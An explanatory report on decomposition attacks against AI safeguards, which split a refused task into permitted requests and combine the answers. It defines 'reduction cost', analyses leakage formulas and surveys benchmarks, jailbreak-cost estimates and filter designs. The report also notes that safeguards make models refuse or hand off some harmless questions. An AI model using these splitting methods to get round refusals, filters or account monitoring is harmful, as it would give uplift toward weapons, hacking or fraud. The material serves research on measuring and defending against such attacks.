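# The Cost of Reducing a Forbidden Task to Permitted Ones as a Measure of AI Safeguards

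## How safeguards judge requests, and why a task can be split around them

Safeguards are the measures companies take to try to keep the large language models they offer to the public from helping with tasks such as making biological weapons, breaking into computer systems or running frauds. Developers usually test a safeguard by asking the model for something harmful, either directly or with a trick, and counting how often it gives harmful help. But someone who is refused the whole task may ask for smaller pieces that look harmless and combine the answers elsewhere, which this test does not measure.

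A *forbidden task* is one that the model refuses when someone asks for it whole. A *permitted request* is one that the safeguards allow when it is judged alone. An honest user may ask the same question that someone else uses as a step in a forbidden task, and most of the difficulty comes from that overlap.

### The layers of protection

Developers use several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, the others still work. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a review for policymakers, calls this strategy defence-in-depth, with layers in training, deployment and monitoring after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a fairly detailed public account of one such set of safeguards. It is the safety document released with what was then the company's most capable public model.

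The innermost layer is trained refusal, meaning that developers train the model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. On OpenAI's biology test, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to the most severe prompts and 0.978 for not refusing benign ones, compared with 0.943 and 0.989 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On this test, then, Astra is much safer but slightly more likely to refuse benign prompts.

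The next safeguard is a set of filters, separate models called classifiers that read the user's messages, the model's replies or both. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, attempts to trick an unguarded version of the company's Claude model succeeded 86% of the time, and the first generation of classifiers cut that to 4.4%. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%.

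OpenAI runs its filter in two steps. A fast classifier checks only whether a message touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the kind of help the reply contains and blocks the high-risk kinds. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while the model is writing, and can pause the answer until a second check clears it.

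A filter can trigger responses other than refusal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding hidden instructions that steer the model's answer. The system can also hand the question to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some biology questions to Claude Fable 5. An August 2026 update reduced those handovers by about 85% in the company's testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Presumably most of the earlier handovers were ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Any filter strict enough to stop the harmless-looking pieces of a forbidden task would catch even more of these questions.

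The outermost layer is account-level review. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then restrict or ban it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025 for policy violations of all kinds. Both companies' enforcement therefore applies to users as well as to individual texts. OpenAI also has programs that give vetted biologists and security researchers help that the general public cannot get.

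Most safeguards that can stop an answer in real time examine only one request or one conversation. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most language model services rely on *stateless* defences, which judge only the current request. A *stateful* monitor also takes earlier requests into account. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* that developers typically test safety one interaction at a time, too.

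Some safeguards now look across multiple interactions. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which lets it spot behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards that handle context from several conversations better than before, and monitors with a wider view for users whom the company already considers high-risk. Someone whose every question looks ordinary may never enter that group. Certain requests through OpenAI's programming interface also carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the company's monitor for misbehaving models, which is separate from its misuse filter, cannot connect them into one history.

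### Jailbreaks and decomposition attacks

A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because someone who finds one can get help with many harmful requests. Anthropic ran a bug bounty that offered outsiders money to break its first classifiers, and the participants found a universal jailbreak.

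Jailbreaks vary widely in form, and some spread their aim over a long conversation. Every successful jailbreak makes the model produce something the developer forbids, so a filter that recognised every forbidden answer would in principle stop them all.

A *decomposition attack* removes that feature. As a harmless example, suppose a model refuses to help anyone build a robot, and a hobbyist wants a small one that follows a line of tape across the floor. The hobbyist asks in one conversation how long a certain battery will run a certain load, in another which motor can turn a wheel of a given weight, and in a third how a light sensor distinguishes dark tape from a pale floor. The model answers all three. An electric-bicycle owner, a model-railway builder and a photographer might have asked the same things. No single answer explains how to build a robot, and a filter that blocked these questions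 would block ordinary questions about batteries, motors and sensors.

Two jobs remain outside the model. The *splitter* has to know that a line-following robot needs a battery, a motor and a sensor, and turn that knowledge into questions. The *combiner* has to assemble the answers and notice, for instance, that the recommended battery gives the wrong voltage for the recommended motor. Splitting and combining together make up a *reduction* of the forbidden task to permitted requests. A decomposition attack is the misuse of a model through a reduction.

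The model that can answer questions about motors, together with its refusals, filters and monitors, is the *guarded model*. The splitter and the combiner may be one person, several people or a *local model*, meaning a weaker model without safeguards that the attacker runs privately. The provider can't see what happens on the attacker's computer. It receives only three questions about hobby electronics, none of which has to contain the word "robot".

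Sun and colleagues state these conditions more exactly and use them to choose tasks for their experiments. First, the guarded model must refuse the task when asked directly. Second, the attacker's local model must be unable to complete the task without help. Third, the local model must be able to split the task into two or more requests, each of which a stateless classifier should allow. No single answer can be enough to complete the task, but all of them together must be. The second condition is needed because the guarded model's answers would have added nothing if the hobbyist already knew everything about batteries, motors and sensors.

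Researchers call the amount added *uplift*. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it for a set of tasks $T$ as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of the tasks that an attack on the guarded model completes (its *attack success rate*) and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the local model completes alone. An attack that succeeds on 60% of tasks sounds alarming, but if the local model manages 55% unaided, the guarded model has contributed five percentage points.

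A task need not be split into many pieces. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces *DecompBench*, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools). These tasks break into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six. Such pieces are also hard to detect. Brown and colleagues mapped how a small open model, Llama-3-8B, represents different prompts internally. Jailbreak prompts landed close to the questions that guarded models refuse, while the pieces of split tasks landed mostly among benign questions. Classifiers also had much more trouble with the pieces than with the jailbreaks.

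Even pieces that look mostly harmless often go unanswered. In the same experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 3% of the harmful biology questions when asked directly, and 42% of the pieces into which an automated splitter had broken them. For GPT-5, the figures were about 1% and 48%. Many of the pieces that a splitter proposes are therefore not permitted requests, and the attacker has to find others or do without.

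### Where the argument came from

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general case against relying on filters. It models a filter as a function that checks whether a single text is in a set $P$ of permissible texts. The filter passes a text in $P$ unchanged and replaces any other text with one in $P$, such as a refusal.

Judging even a single text is difficult. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's text how it will behave, so no filter can reliably sort all harmful programs from harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. But they think the practical problem is nearly as bad, and point to the long struggle to detect malicious software.

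Their argument about splitting is more damaging, because it works even against a filter that never makes a mistake. Take an impermissible text $w$. It consists of parts $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that joins them:

$$w = S(e_1, \ldots, e_n).$$

In the robot example, the parts are the three answers and the structure is the wiring plan. The user requests each part in a separate conversation, and the filter correctly classifies each one as belonging to $P$. The structure never passes through the filter, since the user already has it. Glukhov and colleagues named such attacks mosaic prompts and noted that Isaac Asimov had described the same loophole in his own Three Laws of Robotics. In his example, several robots each carry out a step that looks innocent, and together they poison a human.

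This argument establishes that reductions exist, but it provides very little evidence about whether they are useful. Any text can be split into letters, and every useful model will print a letter on request, but a user must already have the text to request the right letters in the right order. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and conclude that the practical risk must be assessed case by case.

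In their worst case, an output filter that allows only two different replies can still, in theory, let a forbidden text through at one bit per reply, if the model follows instructions perfectly and nothing checks the incoming instructions. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 replies. A provider with even a crude limit on the number of requests would probably notice.

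At the other extreme, a provider could allow only a fixed list of inputs and outputs and verify every combination in advance. This would prevent people from splitting a forbidden task into permitted ones, but the system would be more like a large lookup table than a general assistant, and checking every combination could take an unreasonable amount of work. Between these extremes, Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers often use tools such as access controls and user monitoring to manage risks they cannot eliminate.

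Two papers took up the argument. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the information leaked in a series of permitted answers moves an attacker towards a forbidden one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker who sends each piece of a task to whichever model suits it best, and found that pairs of models completed harmful tasks much more often than either model alone.

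These two set-ups make different tasks possible. An attacker who splits a task across requests to one guarded model must personally do every piece that the model would refuse, and so cannot complete a task with a plainly harmful step that is beyond their own ability. An attacker who also has a local model can give it the harmful pieces, provided that they are easy enough for it, and send the hard, harmless pieces to the guarded model.

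Each of the two models may well pass a safety test on its own, the guarded one because it refuses and the local one because it lacks the ability. Together, they can still fail. A developer's test result can therefore become outdated when someone else releases a better downloadable model, even if the developer's own model has not changed. For this reason, Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

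OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. The company assumes that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type. Its stated aim is to make finding one take considerable time and effort, and it spent an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one measured portion of its own automated search for them. The same approach suits these decomposition attacks. A way around a refusal nearly always exists, so the question is how much effort it takes.

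## What reduction cost means and what it is made of

Measuring the effort of getting around a refusal requires defining what counts as getting around it. A useful concept for this is the *reduction*, a way of solving one problem with a helper that answers only questions of another kind. It comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are.

Take a calculator that can add, subtract, halve and square numbers but has no multiplication key. Its owner can still multiply, because

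$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

Two squarings and some easy arithmetic give the product, so multiplication reduces to squaring. Removing the multiplication key adds very little work for someone who knows the formula, and a good deal more for someone who doesn't. In a decomposition attack, the forbidden task corresponds to multiplication and the permitted requests to squaring. The splitter has to know the formula, and the combiner does the arithmetic at the end.

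### One question or many

The simplest reductions translate a problem into a single question and use the helper's answer unchanged. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request works roughly like this. Decomposition attacks need the more general kind of reduction, in which the attacker asks many questions and processes the answers.

A task can take far fewer questions when later questions can depend on earlier answers. Suppose a helper has a secret whole number from 1 to a million and reveals only whether it is larger than a number the player picks. A player who halves the remaining range each time finds the secret in at most 20 questions. A player who must submit every question in advance needs 999,999 to be sure of finding it. Computer scientists call the first player's questions *adaptive* and the second player's *nonadaptive*.

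Experiments on decomposition attacks have used both fixed and adaptive plans. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the local model wrote one plan, with one request per piece, before it received any answers. The local models that Russinovich and colleagues tested could request help when they got stuck, try out the reply and then choose the next request. A test with a fixed plan may therefore overestimate the cost for an attacker who adapts.

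### Where the analogy breaks down

Complexity theorists also use reductions to prove that problems are hard. If problem A can be reduced to problem B with little computation, and A is hard, then B must be hard too. A provider would value a comparable proof that no short series of permitted questions can complete a given forbidden task, but nobody seems to have one for a realistic task.

The nearest thing is a formula in *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) for the minimum number of queries an attack needs,

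$$N_{\min} = \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{I},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the attacker will accept and $I$ is the information that each query leaks. With one bit per query and an error rate of 1 in 1,024, the minimum is ten queries. At a tenth of a bit it is 100. But someone has to measure $I$ for each model and attack, and a new attack may extract more. The experiments behind the formula also covered jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack, not splitting.

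Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the subject in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. They model an attacker who sends $k$ allowed questions and a composer $C$ that turns the answers $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ into a single output. The risk is the probability that this output falls in a forbidden set. They prove that this risk differs by at most $\sqrt{k\Delta/2}$ from the risk with a model that perfectly imitates the training data, where $\Delta$ measures how far the real model's answers depart from that perfect imitation. The theorem concerns the probability of success and does not measure the reduction cost. The bound is also loose. With five questions, it reaches 1, and so rules nothing out, once $\Delta$ reaches 0.4 (in natural-log units). An answer of 300 tokens (word fragments) reaches that value with an average departure of little more than 0.001 per token.

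A second difference is that the theorist's helper, called an *oracle*, always answers correctly, whereas language models refuse some questions and get others wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that consult an oracle such as human judgment. It calls a computation *robust* if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The paper is about checking the work of AI systems, but the distinction also applies to an attacker who combines a model's answers. If one wrong piece ruins the result, the attacker must check every piece, which may take the expertise the attacker lacks. Spot checks or repeated questions may be enough when the result tolerates a few errors.

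Finally, an oracle accepts a fixed list of questions, whereas what a guarded model permits varies with context. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) put 75 cybersecurity requests to eight models, first directly and then broken into steps within a conversation. The models complied with 74.2% of the direct requests and 57.2% of the split ones. Even for benign requests, compliance fell from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200. Among the answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to earlier parts of the conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. A request is therefore permitted with some probability, which depends on the model and the setting.

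### The cheapest route that works

With those qualifications, the reduction cost of a forbidden task $T$ is

$$C_p(T) = \min_{\rho\,:\,\Pr[\rho \text{ completes } T]\,\ge\,p} \text{effort}(\rho),$$

where $\rho$ runs over the reductions that a given attacker could carry out and $p$ is a stated chance of success, such as 90%. In words, it is the effort of the cheapest detour that works often enough.

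Some parts of the effort are additive. Each request requires fees and time, and each account requires money or paperwork. Each refusal adds work, because the attacker must retry the refused piece, find a substitute or do that piece without help.

Skill plays a different role because it determines which reductions an attacker can use. The calculator's owner, for example, can use the reduction only if they know the formula. A reduction cost is therefore specific to a kind of attacker and the local model they have.

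Quality lost in assembly multiplies the other costs, because an attacker whose combined answer often fails may have to repeat the whole process. The risk of being caught is the hardest part to estimate because the consequences vary by attacker, from an afternoon spent opening a new account after a ban to an investigation that could lead to prison.

Because reduction cost is defined as a minimum, an experiment can only establish an upper bound on it. If researchers find a reduction that takes 20 requests, the cost is at most 20 requests, and someone else may find one that takes eight. Blocking the 20-request reduction raises the cost at most to the number of requests that the next shortest reduction takes.

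*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) scores phishing detectors by what it costs to evade them. More accurate detectors were no more robust in the median case as long as low-cost evasive changes remained available. Prohibiting the main low-cost changes made evasion impossible in some cases but did not change its cost in the others.

### A worked example

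Suppose a forbidden task splits into six pieces, and the guarded model allows each piece half the time, independently on every try. A piece then takes two requests on average, so all six take 12. Suppose also that the assembled answer works 60% of the time and that each failure means starting again. The average cost of a success is

$$\frac{6 \times 2}{0.6} = 20 \text{ requests}.$$

More generally, if the model allows piece $i$ with probability $a_i$ and assembly works with probability $s$, the average is $\frac{1}{s}\sum_i \frac{1}{a_i}$.

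An attacker who wants a 90% chance of success must plan for more than the average number of requests. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 84% with two full runs and 94% with three, so the attacker must plan for three runs, or about 36 requests.

The example also shows which defences matter. If the provider halves the chance of getting one piece, the average rises only from 20 requests to about 23, but halving the chance for all six doubles it to 40. If the provider never allows one indispensable piece, this reduction fails, and the attacker needs another way to split the task or another source for that piece.

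The reduction cost depends heavily on whether the attacker can keep the answers already collected. If a single refusal spoiled the whole run, only one run in 64 would yield all six pieces. At six requests per run and 60% success in assembly, a success would take 640 requests on average. Providers have little control over whether the attacker keeps the answers, since they are stored on the attacker's computer.

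At five cents each, the 20 requests would cost a dollar. But ten of them would be refused, and if each refusal carried a 1% risk of losing the account, the attacker would face roughly a one-in-ten chance of a ban. For a task like this one, the fee is probably the least important part of the reduction cost.

The weakest assumption is that each retry has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. The 48% of pieces that GPT-5 answered for Brown and colleagues is a share of different pieces, whereas "half the time" in the example is the chance that the same piece gets through on each try. If GPT-5 always answers one half of the pieces and never the other half, retrying an unanswered piece doesn't help.

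### What published measures count

Several published measures come close to reduction cost. The closest is the "safeguard evasion cost" curve in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a developer hire people to attack its safeguards and plot the time each person spends against the number of harmful requests they get fulfilled. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).

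The developer accounts for bans separately, because constant bans would make the main test slow and erratic. The attackers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever a ban would have occurred. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then compares the total with an estimate of how long would-be attackers are willing to spend.

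This measures retries, accounts and time in a single unit. However, the curve counts only the harmful requests fulfilled. A later step, which models overall risk, addresses whether the attacker can turn the answers into a finished result. Clymer and colleagues also describe a hypothetical developer, so they report no measured cost.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak. The estimate is roughly the price of an attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks tried, times the attempts spent on each. For chemical threats, the estimated cost against Grok 4.5 was $102 for an attacker who screens candidates on eight requests before fully testing the promising ones, and $719 for an attacker who fully tests every candidate. The safeguard is the same in both cases,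 so the sevenfold difference comes entirely from the attacker's method.

They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists for these models, they report a statistical lower bound on its cost of about $14,200 per domain. The estimates take the FAR.AI toolkit as given, and the tests did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. An attacker pays for a universal jailbreak once and can use it on many requests, whereas a reduction may need a new split for each new forbidden task.

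*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler formula, dividing the average budget used per attack by the attack success rate. Ten requests per attempt and a 25% success rate give 40 requests per success. Dividing this by the same figure for an undefended model shows how many times the defence multiplies the budget needed per success. The result is an average for whichever attack the researchers ran, so a clumsy attack makes a defence look strong.

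Sun and colleagues give the fullest list of the parts of reduction cost. They count requests, retries, separate identities, padding, computation, time, tokens and money over an attacker's whole campaign, but their main results are success rates rather than a total cost.

None of these works defines reduction cost this way. The definition above synthesizes their ideas by taking the minimum over ways of splitting a task, treating skill as a limit on which reductions are available, and including assembly failures and the risk of detection in one total. There is no established metric by this name and no agreed way to convert skill or risk into dollars.

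### When a test measures a reduction at all

Any reduction cost depends on success rates, which are easy to misread. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which AI system is safer rest on attack success rates that are not comparable. Sun and colleagues set three conditions for their tasks that are a start toward measuring reductions properly: the guarded model refuses the whole task, the local model fails alone, and each piece is allowed. A result also means little unless the guarded model could do the task without safeguards and the assembled answer works. Existing benchmarks apply different subsets of these conditions.

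If the guarded model does not refuse the whole task, there is no refusal to get around. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset when asked directly. An attack that split those questions would score very well, but its score would not measure safeguards.

The cybersecurity tests by Russinovich and colleagues have a milder version of this problem. GPT-5.5, with its ordinary safeguards on, solved 32 of 43 hacking puzzles when asked outright, so the researchers added an instruction telling the model to refuse such tasks and repeated it after every piece. They regard this as a stricter test, and in one sense it is, but it measures the cost of getting around an added policy, on puzzles that an ordinary customer could have asked GPT-5.5 to solve directly.

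The strongest local model, working alone with the same supporting software, had already solved 18 of those 32 puzzles, leaving only 14 that it could not solve.

The supporting software can add more to the score than the guarded model does. On the biology tasks in the same study, the local model scored 62.3 out of 100 alone, 75.3 with the software, and 83.1 with both the software and GPT-5.5's help. The software, which included material from the scoring guide, accounts for 13 of the 20.8 points gained. Comparing only the first and last scores would have made GPT-5.5's contribution look more than twice as large as it was.

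Failed attacks can also mislead. GPT-5.5 could not solve 11 of the 43 puzzles even when asked outright, so a decomposition attack's failure on those puzzles would not be evidence that the safeguards worked. A test therefore needs a version of the model that will attempt the whole task. For biology, the providers' filters blocked so many direct requests that Russinovich and colleagues could not establish what the models could do. A small gain there could reflect good safeguards or a lack of ability.

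When the pieces are themselves harmful, a better filter on single requests could stop the attack, so the test measures how good the filter is. *Hidden in Plain Sight* checked for this by showing each piece of its tasks, without its context, to three filter models, which judged about 97% of the pieces benign.

Permission can also be partial. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, eight models answered about 90% of the pieces without refusal. GPT-5.2 refused fewer than 2% outright but partly refused another 19%. Partial refusals can still contain useful fragments. Brown and colleagues' figure of 48% for GPT-5 comes from much harder biology questions, chosen because guarded models refuse them. An allowance rate from one set of tasks therefore can't be used to estimate the reduction cost for another.

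Many apparent successes fail the last condition, that the assembled answer works. Sun and colleagues began their final screening with 491 programming tasks. Commercial models refused all of them when asked for the whole task, and the local model produced a properly formed plan for splitting each one. When the researchers ran the returned pieces and tested the combined programs, only 262 tasks passed. Checking only the plans would have counted the other 229 as successes.

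Such checks are easiest for software, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. For biology, Russinovich and colleagues used a language model to grade written answers against an expert's scoring guide. They acknowledge that a higher score may not mean greater ability in the real world. A reduction cost for a biological task is therefore much less certain than one for a program, even when both are the same number of requests.

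## What permitted answers give away

The number of requests a reduction needs depends on how much each answer helps. One precise permitted answer may help more than ten vague ones. In a 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues proposed measuring an answer's help by how much more certain the attacker becomes about something the provider wants to withhold.

### Attackers who want knowledge

Most safety tests assume what Glukhov and colleagues call a *security adversary*, an attacker who wants the model to produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. The attacker scores 1 if the model produces such an output and 0 if it doesn't, and the model is secure if the attacker can't score 1 with any question.

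An *inferential adversary* wants the answer to a forbidden question, from any source. This attacker starts with some belief about each possible answer, asks the guarded model up to $k$ questions, and revises those beliefs after reading the replies. Each reply may be harmless on its own, as in a decomposition attack.

The idea comes from privacy research. Organisations used to remove names from datasets before releasing them, but researchers still identified people by combining attributes that revealed little separately. Differential privacy, developed in response, adds random noise to limit how much a release can reveal about any one person. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies a similar attack on confidential text given to a model. The attacker sends ordinary queries and infers a yes-or-no fact about the text from the harmless replies. The attacker can practise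 beforehand on the public version of the same model without the text's owner seeing.

### The leakage formula

Glukhov and colleagues call their measure *impermissible information leakage*. For a question with one forbidden answer, it is

$$L = p_{\text{after}} \ln \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the attacker gives the forbidden answer before and after the exchange. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

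If the attacker's belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is $0.9 \times \ln 9$, or about 1.98 nats. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is only about 0.02 nats. Belief grows ninefold in both cases, so the logarithm alone would rate them as equally bad. Multiplying by the final belief makes sense because the second attacker still thinks the right answer is very unlikely. Checking only whether the attacker's best guess is now correct would miss some leakage, such as a rise from 0.51 to 0.99.

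The formula accounts for a form of uplift, in that the same reply leaks less to an expert than to a novice. An attacker who starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.9 gains 0.53 nats, about a quarter of what the attacker who started at 0.1 gained.

The measure also leaves out anything that makes the attacker more certain of a permissible answer. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, would include that too. Neither measure captures ability, since someone who has become certain of the right answer to a chemistry question may still be unable to do any chemistry.

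### A limit over many answers

A provider could try to cap the leakage. Glukhov and colleagues call a defence *information censorship* if it keeps the expected leakage over the model's possible replies below a limit $\varepsilon$ for every attacker in a specified set and every choice of $k$ questions.

Nobody could check this directly. From just 1,000 possible questions, an attacker can choose more than a quadrillion different sets of six. Glukhov and colleagues therefore cap each reply separately and bound the total by

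$$L_k \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j,$$

where $D_j$ measures how strongly reply $j$ depends on the earlier replies, once the true answer to the forbidden question is fixed.

The extra terms cover information that replies reveal only in combination. Suppose the code to a safe is the last three digits of the sum of two random numbers. Learning one number reveals nothing about the code, but anyone who has both can work it out. A cap on what each reply reveals by itself would not prevent this leak.

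If the replies have no such dependence, the limit grows in proportion to the number of questions, $k$. A cap of 0.05 nats per reply allows 0.3 nats over six questions and 5 nats over 100, which is more than it takes to go from a 1% guess to certainty. To keep the total fixed, the provider has to make each reply less informative as $k$ rises, but it may not know $k$ if the attacker uses accounts it cannot link.

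Leakage can exceed even the proportional limit. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, with a 10% chance for box A and 45% each for B and C, and only "box A" is a forbidden answer. The model refuses to say whether the prize is in A but will say whether it is in B and whether it is in C. Either answer alone leaks 0.06 nats on average, but both together leak 0.23, because two noes identify box A. The replies depend only on where the prize is, so the $D_j$ terms are zero and the formula gives a limit of 0.12.

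The error is in the last step of the proof. That step is valid if leakage about every possible answer counts, but not if only leakage about forbidden answers counts. A provider can restore the proportional limit by capping what each reply reveals about all possible answers, including permitted ones. This cap is stricter, and honest users would lose more from it.

### From leakage to a number of requests

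The amount each reply leaks also sets a minimum number of requests needed to learn a secret, but the simple formula for that minimum in *Bits Leaked per Query* is unreliable for yes-or-no secrets. A single one-bit reply can reveal such a secret completely, yet the formula gives a minimum of ten requests for an error rate of 1 in 1,024.

The same paper has a sounder version for a secret with $K$ equally likely values:

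$$N \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\log_2 K - 1}{I},$$

where $\delta$ is the error rate the attacker will accept and $I$ is the most information, in bits, that one reply can carry about the secret. With 1,024 possible values and a 10% error rate, the numerator is 8. An attacker who learns half a bit per reply needs at least 16 requests, and one who learns a twentieth of a bit needs at least 160.

This gives a lower bound on reduction cost, which experiments can't provide. But it requires a reliable upper limit on $I$, and a provider has no obvious way to get one for free-form answers. What the provider displays greatly affects how many queries an attacker needs. In the paper's experiments on jailbreaks, hidden instructions and deleted knowledge, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers, but a few dozen when they also saw its reasoning.

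### Withholding answers at random

To show that information censorship is possible at all, Glukhov and colleagues describe a very simple defence. The model answers with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. The provider sets

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}},\, 1\right),$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest expected leakage from any single question. If the worst question would leak 1 nat and the cap is 0.05, the model answers one request in 20.

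An honest user's expected benefit falls by the same factor, to 5% of what it was. Either kind of user can ask again, since each try gets a new random draw. An attacker with six pieces would then need about 120 requests instead of six, and an honest user with one question would need about 20 instead of one. The reduction cost rises twentyfold, but so does the number of requests an honest user needs. This increase would help only if the extra requests hurt attackers more than honest users, for example by making attackers easier to notice.

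The guarantee also requires that an empty reply reveal nothing. Empty replies meet this condition if a coin flip decides when to give them, regardless of the question's content. An ordinary refusal often doesn't, because the attacker can infer from it that the question was close to something important.

### Why honest users pay

Random withholding is crude, and a better defence might do less damage. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every defence of this type. Let $U$ be what an honest user wants to know, $V$ what an attacker wants to know, and $Y$ the model's reply. Then

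$$I(U;Y) \le \varepsilon + H(U \mid V) + I_{\text{perm}}(V;Y).$$

The left side is how much the honest user learns. On the right, $H(U \mid V)$ is the uncertainty left in the honest user's answer once the attacker's answer is known, and $I_{\text{perm}}$ is how much the reply reveals about permissible answers to the attacker's question. The inequality must hold for every attacker the provider wants to stop, so the attacker with the lowest total on the right limits how much the honest user can learn.

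Suppose a householder who has lost a key and a burglar both want to know which method opens a certain lock. The burglar's answer settles the householder's question, so $H(U \mid V)$ is zero. If every possible answer is also forbidden, the last term disappears and the householder can learn at most $\varepsilon$. For someone asking how to bake bread, $H(U \mid V)$ is large and the inequality allows a full answer. The unavoidable loss of help therefore falls on what might be called *matched benign requests*, in which an honest user needs the same help as an attacker.

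The proof is short and its algebra is sound, so the argument depends on its assumptions. The most important is that the defence treats everyone alike, because it sees only the question and the model's draft answer, not who is asking. A provider that can verify who is a locksmith can answer locksmiths and refuse burglars. Programs for vetted biologists and security researchers exist to make the same kind of distinction. The theorem is best read as a limit on what providers can achieve without knowing who their users are.

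The provider must also be able to list the forbidden answers and estimate what attackers already believe. If it leaves out an important type of attacker, the cap offers no guarantee against that attacker. The measure of the honest user's benefit counts only information about a question, so it leaves out much of what people use models for, such as editing a letter.

The cap applies to an average. A limit of 0.05 nats would allow a 1% chance that a reply takes the attacker from 1% confidence in the right answer to certainty, because that contributes only 0.046 nats. For a catastrophic harm, a provider would probably also want to limit how much the worst reply can reveal.

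*SNEAK* (2026), a test built around a word game, provides some experimental evidence of a similar trade-off. A model has to send a message that helps an ally identify a secret without letting an opponent work it out. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the opponent, and no model consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage. The secrets were harmless and the model was told that it had an opponent, so the test is only an analogy for requests from strangers.

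### The first measurements

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues tested whether splitting a question leaks more information than a jailbreak does. They selected 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions meant to stand in for hazardous knowledge. A filter model had classed all 99 as unsafe. The target model was Llama-3.1-70B, with filters on its inputs and outputs. The attacker's local model was one of two much smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each tested separately.

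The researchers recorded the probability that each local model gave the correct option before and after sending up to six requests to the guarded model. For comparison, the same local models ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. The average leakage was as follows.

| Local model | Subject | Splitting | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
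| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

For an attacker who starts with a one-in-four guess, 0.95 nats corresponds to about 81% confidence in the right answer, and 0.43 nats to about 55%. Splitting did better in all four comparisons, though the gap for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. Splitting also triggered the filters less often. In biology with Mistral, they flagged an average of 0.34 interactions per splitting attack and 1.15 per jailbreak.

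The published version of the paper, by Glukhov and colleagues, reports a larger experiment with four guarded models and 744 questions, including some on cybersecurity. Splitting again leaked more than the jailbreak. One of the models had gone through *unlearning*, training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Its score on the dataset's biology questions fell from 82% to 44%, yet splitting attacks worked about as well on it as before. Presumably the pieces drew on general knowledge that the unlearning had left in place. The unlearning also did not target chemistry, which supplied 283 of the questions.

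Some reductions failed because the pieces left out context that the guarded model needed, especially in cybersecurity, where a question might depend on a long program. Others failed because the original question asked for a single fact that nobody could work out from simpler facts. In those cases, the local model sometimes asked the original question again instead of breaking it into simpler ones.

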